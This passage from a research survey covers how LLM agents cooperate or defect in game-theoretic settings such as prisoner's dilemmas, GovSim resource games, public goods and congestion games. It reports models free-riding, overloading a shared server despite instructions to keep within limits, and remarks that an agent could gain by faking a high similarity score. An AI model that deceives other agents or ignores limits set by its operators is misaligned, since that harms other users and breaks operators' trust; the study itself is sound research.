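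In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns a starting probability to that possibility, and assumes that if the other is not a copy, its strategy comes independently from some pool. At first both defect. Because they always make the same move, they grow more confident that they are copies, and once they think it more likely than not, they cooperate from then on. If the starting probability is too low, they defect forever. If, say, a quarter of the strategies in the pool always defect, the agents will cooperate only if the starting probability is above 20 per cent.

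In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents that plan optimally converge on stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They propose replacing the Nash equilibrium with the embedded equilibrium for such agents. By contrast, Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. The results may differ because agents in the first study could infer from earlier play that they were similar, while those in the second had no such evidence. If so, the Nash equilibrium is still the better forecast for agents that know nothing about each other.

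### How LLMs respond to similarity

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests this idea by having nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each model was told that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. Both players earned 2 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it earned 3 and the other earned 0. Under the b-similarity theory, cooperating gives the higher expected score when similarity is above 50 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

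Six of the models went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and most of the change had happened by 60 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, even against a supposed exact match, because it judged defection to be dominant. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never above that. It sometimes explained that two agents who reason identically will both see that defection is dominant. Each setting had only ten samples, so small differences mean little.

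The models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they cited their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. They also responded to incentives. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperation, which lowered the theoretical threshold to 20 or 10 per cent, three of the models almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 10 and 30 per cent.

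The cluster had trouble cooperating in a larger group. In a public goods game with three players, the theoretical threshold was again 50 per cent, but only Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates above it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. The experiment did not include games with four players.

The models also gave too much weight to similarity scores from irrelevant sources. In some runs, the researchers told them the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent decides. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded the score, but they sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent.

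Real similarity scores are harder to use because someone has to choose what to compare. When the researchers scored similarity by how often two models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected, earning 1.02 points on average. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave higher scores and earned 1.62. Tewolde, who worked on both projects, concludes that agents tend to overestimate how similar they are to other models.

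An agent on the cluster does worse if it overestimates how similar the others are to it. Suppose one agent uses 12.5 units because it believes the others will do the same, but the other three best-respond and use about 21.9 each. The trusting agent earns 273, compared with 400 in the Nash equilibrium, and the others earn 479 each. An agent could therefore gain by faking a high similarity score.

### What training in economics changes

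A model trained on economics might learn to expect other agents to be self-interested, as textbooks often assume. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters, that was trained on economics problems. The model first imitated 868 worked solutions from a stronger model, then practised on 1,800 questions with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 48 to 63 per cent. The training did not include play against other agents.

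The researchers then had copies of the model play each other in ten games, 20 times each. The share of plays that ended in a Nash equilibrium rose from 59 to 69 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training gave the model an "equilibrium prior", a general tendency towards mutual best responses. They count the rise as an improvement, although the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

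The result is weak evidence that economics training makes models more selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model already defected in 95 per cent of plays before the training, so the equilibrium rate had little room to rise, and it reached 100 per cent. The rate rose much more in games where playing the equilibrium doesn't threaten cooperation, such as one in which two players must decide who goes first. In competition between two sellers, the game most like the cluster, the rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent.

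Learning in actual markets may have a different effect from studying textbooks. Trivedi and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which pricing algorithms competed with each other and learned, without communicating, to restrain themselves and charge customers more than the competitive price.

Researchers have debated the same question about people for decades. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that economics graduate students contributed about 20 per cent of their money to a public good, compared with 49 per cent for other participants. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that economics students defected in 60 per cent of prisoner's dilemma games, while other students defected in 39 per cent. They also surveyed students at the beginning and end of a term. Students taught economics by a game theorist came to expect less honesty from themselves and others than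 astronomy students did.

Critics replied that selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Marwell and Ames's students had just begun their graduate course, which fits that explanation. Others doubted that people's behavior in games predicts their behavior elsewhere. In 1996 Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left addressed envelopes containing cash in university classrooms, and economics students returned more of them than other students did. Experiments on models avoid the problem of self-selection, because researchers can test the same model before and after training, but the model may still behave differently outside the games.

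### Whether expecting selfishness produces it

Frank, Gilovich and Regan's survey raises the worry that people or agents who learn to expect selfishness will become selfish in response. Whether a self-interested agent would do so depends on the game.

Pessimism would harm cooperation in the stag hunt. With the payoffs of the shared cache described earlier, filling the cache is worthwhile only for an agent that is more than 75 per cent confident that its partner will do the same. If training lowers that confidence from 80 to 70 per cent, the agent works alone. A partner that sees this will soon work alone too, and the pessimistic forecast comes true. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested agent defects whatever it expects, so pessimism can harm cooperation there only among agents that would cooperate if they expected their partner to.

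On the cluster, a self-interested agent takes less when it is pessimistic about the others. It uses 31.25 units if it expects them to show restraint and 20 if it expects equilibrium play. Economics training could increase use by an agent that takes 12.5 units because it believes the others will choose as it does. If the training teaches it to treat their choices as independent of its own, its best choice rises to 20, and four agents with the same training would each earn 400 instead of 625. In this game the loss comes from the assumption of independence, which an agent can learn without coming to think any worse of the others.

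Equilibrium rates like those of Zhou and colleagues cannot separate the two effects, because they measure moves, not forecasts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompting method that could help, in which the model predicts its opponent's move before choosing its own. Researchers could collect these predictions before and after economics training and check whether they change when the model considers a different move of its own.

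## How AI agents behave when no rule binds them

A self-interested agent on the cluster uses 20 units, while one that aims for the best group outcome uses 12.5. Researchers have tested whether LLM agents behave more like the first or the second by putting them in shared-resource games without quotas, prices or binding agreements. Some models almost always cooperate, others almost never do, and a few contribute even when it helps nobody.

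### GovSim and its reproduction

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation, GovSim, in which five copies of one model fished a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Researchers call an experiment with identical copies *self-play*. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked freely. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit, but the lake collapsed if the stock fell below 5 tons. Starting from a full lake, the five agents could therefore take 10 tons each every month without shrinking the stock. GovSim used the same mathematics for two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river.

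The researchers ran 15 models five times in each scenario and counted how often the resource lasted all 12 months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo at 40 per cent. Most of the other models never made the resource last the year, and many used it up in the first month, before they had a chance to talk.

The weaker models seem to have misjudged the consequences of their choices, and greed alone doesn't explain these early collapses well. If four agents each take 10 tons a month, a fifth that takes the remaining 60 at once gets 60 tons, but it would get 120 by taking 10 a month all year. Emptying the lake makes sense only for an agent that expects the others to do the same. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch in isolation, even the best picked a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent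 of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going longer.

Discussion helped the agents conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed it, the four best models overused the resource by 22 per cent more. Telling agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount also helped, lengthening survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues describe this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody does that?" kind. But the message also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many of them could not work out, so having that figure may explain part of the gain.

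Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per setup. Each model passed or failed as it had originally. They then wrote a mathematically equivalent scenario in which housemates must clear away rubbish. Llama 3 8B lasted two months in the fishery but all twelve in the shared house, and most of the other models that had failed in the fishery also succeeded in the house. Some agents proposed taking turns at the chore, which never came up in the fishery.

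Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that combined different models. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake within a month when it played only with its own copies. When one GPT-4o mini joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut its catch after they objected, and the lake lasted the year in every run. With two GPT-4o mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake lasted the year in one run of three. With one GPT-4o mini and four GPT-4 Turbo agents, it lasted less than four months on average, although it lasted the year in every run when GPT-4 Turbo played only with its own copies.

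### Reasoning models as free-riders

Several models that reason at length before answering did worse in a public goods game than models that do not, though they should have done better if poor foresight caused the collapses in GovSim. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. If all seven share one pool, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it gives. Agents could also choose each round to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

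The four conventional models contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average and never gave 5 or fewer, which the researchers counted as free-riding. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, and o1-preview did so in 51 per cent. In groups without sanctions, o1-mini's output included the explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Nobody had told it to maximise its payoff, so an agent can defect without being told to act selfishly.

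The experiment does not show that reasoning in general makes models selfish. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and two of the five setups had only one run. When the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9 to 11 to 13 tokens, although at high effort it alternated between cooperating and free-riding.

Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also associates reasoning with less cooperation. It compares reasoning and non-reasoning models within the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families, so differences between developers are less likely to explain the result.

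### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model may contribute because it weighs the benefits to the group, or out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a collective-risk game to separate these explanations. Six players start with 40 units each, and each contributes 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

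If the players meet the target through equal contributions, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p) units, where p is the risk of loss. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2, so the group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly enough to meet the target when p is above 1/2.

In self-play, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more. When the risk was zero, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed, although this could only lower the contributor's own payoff and helped nobody. Neither concern for the group nor fear of a catastrophe can explain that.

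The researchers then told each agent that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows average contributions in neutrally worded versions of the game, without and then with this selfish goal.

| | No goal, zero risk | Selfish goal, zero risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
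| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The instruction stopped most of the pointless giving at zero risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and a full share when it was high. Claude and Gemini contributed a full share even at 10 per cent risk. In a separate run without the selfish goal, the researchers asked these two models which strategy paid more on average. The models mostly answered correctly, then kept contributing as before. Strong risk aversion could explain this when there is some risk, but not the giving at zero risk.

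Habits that work among copies of one model can fail in mixed groups. Under the original prompt, groups of six Gemini agents met the target in every game by contributing exactly 2 units each round. Qwen agents typically contributed the same amount for nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude agents contributed slightly more than they needed to, so they could make up the shortfall.

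### Selfish instructions and group size

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues that closely resembles the cluster, five agents, each providing a different service, share 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 units. If the requests total R and R is more than 20, each agent receives its request multiplied by (20/R)². An agent's score rises with the computing power it receives.

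If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If one requests 8 and the others request 4, the total is 24. The agent that requested 8 receives 8 × (20/24)², or about 5.6, and the others receive about 2.8 each. Within the permitted range, a larger request gets an agent more, whatever the others request. Requesting 8 is therefore the dominant strategy in a single round, but if all five do it, each receives only 2.

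Huang and colleagues asked the agents both to do their own task well and to keep total requests within the limit. One version of the prompt put the agent's own task first, another put the limit first, and a third set no priority. The agents overloaded the server under all three versions, most severely when the prompt put their own task first. They received reports on the cuts after every round, but some kept their requests high and relied on others to reduce theirs. The experiment was small, with five rounds and three repetitions, but it suggests that asking agents to respect a shared limit may not be enough when a larger request still benefits the agent making it.

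Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group. Each model then turned its strategies into code, so the researchers could run games with hundreds of players without querying a model every round. Across all the situations tested in the public goods game, selfish strategies contributed 8 to 14 per cent of the time, compared with 39 to 68 per cent for group-minded ones.

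The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of others who had earned more. The table shows the results after many rounds of copying, with welfare scaled from 0 (the worst possible total payoff) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with selfish agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 89% |
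| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 91% |
| Common-pool resource | 91 | 15 | 81% |

When agents are in groups of four, some groups happen to contain only group-minded agents, whose members can earn enough that others copy them. This mix almost never occurs in groups of 64, so a selfish agent nearly always has cooperators to exploit and earns more than they do.

Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that a larger population could favour cooperation. The two results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues kept each group at six players and enlarged only the population they drew the groups from. When the whole population is a single group, the agent that contributes least always earns the most, and copying favoured Qwen. In a larger population, users can also copy members of other groups that met their target, and this favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Both simulations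 assume that users switch agents based only on payoffs, but real users may not know how much other people's agents earn.

### Stories and payoff tables

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario has the structure of a two-player game, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Two copies of the same model played each game once, without communicating. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of all scenarios and 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas.

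The researchers then added numerical payoffs to the stories. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which both players suffer badly if neither backs down, the share of socially optimal choices fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, both copies defected in 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. The lack of a story may also help explain why recent models consistently defect in the one-shot dilemmas that Tewolde describes.

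The stories involve wars, elections and medical patients, so a model that cooperates may be trying to protect people outside the game. Models raised fairness, total welfare and safety more often in their written reasoning when they reached the best outcome, which fits this explanation. An agent scheduling computing jobs has less reason to think about anyone else's safety, so its cooperation rate could be closer to the rate for bare payoffs than to the rate for the stories.

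The experiments also differ in repetition. In GovSim, agents fish repeatedly, so one that overfishes has less to catch later and must face the others' complaints. But repetition does not guarantee cooperation, as o1-mini's free-riding over 15 rounds shows.

### Whether more capable models defect more

In the comparison by Cobben and colleagues, a model's capability did not reliably predict how often it cooperated. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with each other in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios and copies of Gemini 3 Pro in 9 per cent, although both were among the leading models of late 2025. Small models also differed widely, from 77 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B to 27 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Among OpenAI's models, in order of release, the rate was 79 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 59 per cent for GPT-5.2. Differences in how developers train their models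 are a more likely explanation than capability alone.

Capability probably matters more for how well an agent pursues whatever goal it has. The weaker models in GovSim destroyed a resource that would have served even a selfish agent for months. In the collective-risk game, most models gave units away with no benefit to themselves until the researchers told them to care only about their own payoff. An agent that makes neither mistake will take more in some games and less in others. With a selfish goal, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and a full share when it was high.

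An agent on the cluster that is told to maximise its own company's payoff and uses the equilibrium amount of 20 units is following a selfish instruction well. Without such an instruction, the outcome depends on the model's default goal, which can differ greatly between models, as it does between o1-mini and Claude Opus 4.5. An operator can find out how models will behave only by testing them with the prompts and partners they will have in use.

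These experiments cannot fully separate the effects of capability from those of obedience. Huynh and colleagues tested agents with a selfish goal and with no goal, while Willis and colleagues tested selfish and group-minded instructions. Both mostly used models suited to cheap, large-scale deployment rather than the most capable ones. A clearer test would give selfish, group-minded and neutral instructions to weaker and stronger models from the same developer, and would include games in which a selfish agent does best by cooperating.

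## Dividing limited capacity among agents that reason alike

On the cluster, an agent that uses too much gains at the others' expense. Agents can also waste a resource without any of them benefiting, for example by all choosing the same server and leaving another idle. Game theorists model such choices as *congestion games*, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) analyses a simple version in which each player picks one facility, such as a road or a server, and gets a payoff that depends only on the facility and how many players pick it. One example is the earlier game with two jobs and two time slots, in which identical agents have no basis for deciding who goes first.

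The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known example in 1994, using a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 do. If they all use the same forecast, it will be wrong, because everyone goes when it predicts a quiet evening and everyone stays at home when it predicts a crowd. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang later studied a simplified version, the minority game. As *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* recounts, they showed that even simple agents can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies are diverse.

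### What randomising achieves

Suppose two identical agents must each send a job to one of two servers, and a server that receives both jobs completes neither. If both agents follow the same fixed rule, such as "use the server with the lower number", they always collide. If each independently picks server 1 with probability p, they collide with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 1/2, where they still collide half the time.

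Suppose ten agents share five slots, and each independently requests a slot with probability one half. They request five slots on average, but exactly five agents request one in only 252 of the 1,024 equally likely cases, or about 25 per cent of rounds. Requests exceed capacity in about 38 per cent of rounds and leave at least one slot empty in another 38 per cent. If each agent requests a slot with probability 0.4 instead, overloads fall to about 17 per cent of rounds, but the agents request only four slots on average.

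These figures assume that the agents choose independently. If all ten follow the same coin flip, each agent still asks for a slot half the time, but half the rounds are overloaded and every slot goes unused in the other half. An operator could not tell the two cases apart from one agent's log alone.

### Whether models can choose differently

Copies of an LLM make somewhat correlated choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and 301 people tasks such as naming any city. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of one model still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for two different models and 4 per cent for two people. The models discussed choosing obscure answers in their written reasoning, so they mostly understood the task, but copies often chose the same obscure answer. When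 the researchers had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12 per cent of the time.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one of two available units. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, compared with the 31.25 per cent expected if each agent had flipped a fair coin. The runs with larger and smaller models may also have differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how much randomness the researchers added.

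Coin flipping is also a demanding standard because the prompt told each agent to maximise its own score. Under the scoring rule, self-interested agents that randomise in equilibrium would each ask for capacity about 65 per cent of the time and overload the system in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models came close to that overload rate, so only the larger ones did clearly worse than self-interested agents would in equilibrium.

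### When learning and diversity help

Even before LLMs, researchers suspected that smarter agents might share capacity less well. According to *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), Rand and Stonedahl found in 2007 that agents in the El Farol problem used capacity less efficiently when they did more computation.

Johnson (March 2026) tested several possible causes separately. Seven devices, each running a language model with 124 to 410 million parameters, competed for a channel that could serve between one and six of them at once. In each round, a device's model read the recent demand figures and predicted the next one. Code turned this prediction into q, the probability that demand would stay within capacity. The device then tried to transmit with probability

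pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

where p is the device's disposition. A device with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

As a baseline, Johnson used independent coin flips, with the chance of transmitting equal to capacity divided by the number of devices. The other four setups were:

- identical models that adjusted their dispositions as they learned from their scores
- different models that did not learn
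- different models that learned
- different models that learned and also formed groups with similar dispositions.

When the channel had room for fewer than about half the devices, coin flips caused the fewest overloads and identical learning models caused the most. With more room, different learning models had almost no overloads, whether or not they formed groups. In versions with 11 and 15 devices, the ranking still changed when capacity was about half the number of devices. In the 15-device version, forming groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40 per cent of the number of devices, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67 per cent.

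Johnson attributes this to the size of the groups. The seven devices usually split into two opposing groups of three and a single device. Demand swings more when larger groups act together, roughly in proportion to the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 here, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven act together. A group of three overloads a channel with room for two, but not one with room for four.

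However, the groups' demand stayed at around three or four devices even when the channel had room for more, so their overload rate was low partly because they left capacity unused. The coin flips are designed to use the full capacity, which leads to overloads in 32 per cent of rounds when the channel has room for two devices and 36 per cent when it has room for five.

Johnson also reports that some devices do well while the system fails. One way for a device to win a round was to hold back during an overload. When the channel had room for only one device, those that tended to follow their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds in the setup with groups, although 92 per cent of rounds were overloaded. For these devices, at least three quarters of all rounds must have been wins in which they transmitted nothing.

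The models were tiny and Johnson programmed the group formation, so the experiment says little about whether larger agents would form such groups themselves.

### Recovered capacity left unused

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested much newer models in a simulated outage. Sixteen agents each had four rounds to complete one job. Server B could complete two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds, then recovered and could complete six jobs per round. The agents' status report was two rounds old, so it still showed A as down after it had recovered.

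The agents first had to find out that A had recovered. In one test, code sent every job to B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 agents choose. When the prompt didn't explain that A could recover, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it in 1,152 decisions. With that explanation and a more detailed status report, Luna tried A 58 per cent of the time and Haiku 99 per cent.

The main test began with nine jobs and one round left. All nine agents saw the same accurate record, which showed that server A had just completed a job. The two servers could complete eight jobs between them, but only six if every agent chose A. Identical agents choosing independently do best if each chooses A with a probability of 74 per cent, in which case they complete 7.40 jobs on average.

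None of the five models reached that figure. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of its requests to B and completed 4.88. The shared record still helped Sol, which completed only 2.12 jobs without it.

Self-interest doesn't explain the crowding, because an agent that joins eight others on A has a two-thirds chance of completing its job but would be certain to complete it on B. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each agent would choose A 81 per cent of the time, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. The agents did not know that nine of them remained, but telling Luna and Haiku this did not stop the crowding.

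The researchers then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

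The last two columns come from the same prompts, grouped differently, and each model chose A about equally often in both. Sol and Gemini completed more jobs when the agents in a group had different numbers, because those agents no longer all reacted the same way.

Crowding does not always waste capacity. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had a second round, Luna and Haiku completed as many jobs as the servers allowed.

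Encouraging agents to think about one another can make crowding worse, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in an earlier experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two roads. When the agents were told only which road had been less crowded, their trips averaged 64 minutes, close to the lowest possible average of 60. When they were also told that many other drivers might switch to that road, about 96 per cent of them avoided it and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip to about 26 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people given the same warning split almost evenly between the roads.

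### Lotteries, turns and deliberate diversity

An operator that controls admission can hold a lottery. If it draws exactly five of ten agents each round, each agent still gets a slot half the time, but there are no overloads or empty slots.

Without such an operator, each agent can follow a rule based on its own random number. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and let the rest choose freely. This raised Haiku's completions from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because Luna also chose B in more than half of its free choices. When the researchers instead told the rest to use A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. They still fell short of eight because the number of agents assigned to each server varied by chance.

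Assigned turns avoid that variation. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested them on the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle in which agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if all of them pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

When five copies of the same model acted at once, they got stuck in 25 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 13 per cent for agents that moved at random. When the copies acted one at a time, three of the five models never got stuck. Claude Opus 4.5 still got stuck in 60 per cent of runs, largely because its copies kept waiting.

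Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest failure rate when all agents acted at once, at 90 per cent. A rule that agents in odd and even seats reach for different forks first reduced this to zero, as did three rounds of messages before each move. A single round left it at 87 per cent. Unlike messaging, the seating rule requires no extra calls to the model.

Making agents differ can help when nobody can assign them roles. An operator can use different models, which Ballestero and colleagues found less likely to make the same choice, or give agents different information. In the road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues warned 5 of 20 agents and gave the others the previous day's travel times. Trips took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. But the best proportion to warn depends on how strongly each group reacts, so an operator would have to find it by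 testing.

### Signals that agents want to obey

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 how a signal can coordinate self-interested agents. A trusted party draws an outcome from publicly known probabilities and privately tells each agent its own part. The arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In the game with two jobs and two time slots, a coin toss can decide who goes first, which is worth as much to each agent on average as taking turns. The agent told to wait obeys because it would otherwise collide with the other agent and earn 0 instead of 2.

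Agents can also use a signal to do better than they would by alternating between equilibria. Ashlagi and colleagues adapt an example from Aumann that could describe two agents sharing a server that crashes if both overuse it.

| | B restrains | B overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A overuses** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the signal picks each of the three outcomes without a crash one third of the time. An agent told to overuse knows that the other will restrain, so it earns 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. An agent told to restrain knows that the other is equally likely to overuse or restrain, so it expects 2.5 whether or not it obeys. Each agent earns 3.33 on average, compared with 3 if they took turns overusing. The recommendations have to be private, because an agent that knew both had been told to restrain would overuse.

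Both agents would earn 4 if they always restrained their use, but no signal can achieve this because each would gain 1 by overusing. A penalty of more than 1 for overuse would achieve it by removing that gain. A signal is therefore enough when each agent does best by doing its part, as long as it expects the others to do theirs. If any agent could gain by deviating from the best outcome, the agents need payments, penalties or some other change to the game.

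The cluster needs such a change. An agent there follows a recommendation only if the recommended amount is a best response to what it expects the others to use. Total use must therefore average at least 80 units across all recommendations, so no signal can raise the expected total payoff above the equilibrium's 1,600.

*The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) cites a similar result for congestion games in which costs rise linearly with the number of users. The best signal improves on the best Nash equilibrium by a factor of at most 1.015, and enforcing the best outcome would improve on that by a further factor of about 1.6. Agents that reason alike may gain much more than this from a signal, because without one they often fail to reach the best equilibrium.

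The signal can be a public number that has nothing to do with the game, such as a clock reading. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014), agents use such a number to share radio channels. For each value of the number, an agent starts with a random channel and keeps it if the transmission succeeds. After a collision, it gives up the channel with some probability, and an agent without a channel takes one it finds free. The agents learn an efficient allocation for each value, and the more values there are, the more fairly they share the channels overall. The common number helps because the agents' initial choices are random, whereas the copies of Sol reacted to their common number in the same way.

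This method assumes that the agents are willing to cooperate. If using a channel is free, a selfish agent can keep transmitting until the others give up. Cigler and Faltings note that the energy a transmission consumes, or a payment such as a price on capacity, can prevent this. A mediator that acts for the agents can also do more than a signal, because it carries out the plan itself.

A mediator can sometimes coordinate agents by promising a payment that it never has to make. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two companies prefer different message formats for their agents, and both lose if the formats don't match. A mediator promises a bonus to any company that uses a certain format when the other does not. Using that format becomes the dominant choice for both companies, so both use it and the mediator never owes the bonus.

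## Repeated play, monitoring and reputation

Repeated play can make self-interested agents on the cluster use less than the equilibrium amount, which a signal alone cannot do. It works if the agents expect to meet again and a defector loses more in later rounds than it gains in the current one.

### When a future loss outweighs a gain

Suppose the four agents share the cluster round after round and each follows a *grim trigger* strategy, using 12.5 units per round until any agent uses more, then 20 units in every later round. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one.

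An agent that defects gains about 352 now. From the next round on it earns 400 instead of 625, so it loses 225 per round. Discounted to the present, those losses add up to 225δ/(1 − δ). Defecting doesn't pay if

352 ≤ 225δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 352/(352 + 225). With unrounded figures this is 25/41, or about 0.61.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance that another round follows. Cooperation among four agents then holds if they expect at least 1.56 more rounds on average. For n agents, the discount factor must be at least (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

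| Agents | Lowest discount factor | Further rounds needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 0.96 | 25.3 |

Large groups need more patience to sustain cooperation because a defector gains more at first and loses less in each later round. In a group of 99, a defector gains 612 at once and then loses only about 24 per round. A less ambitious agreement needs less patience. If four agents agree on 15 units each instead of 12.5, the patience threshold falls from 0.61 to 0.44.

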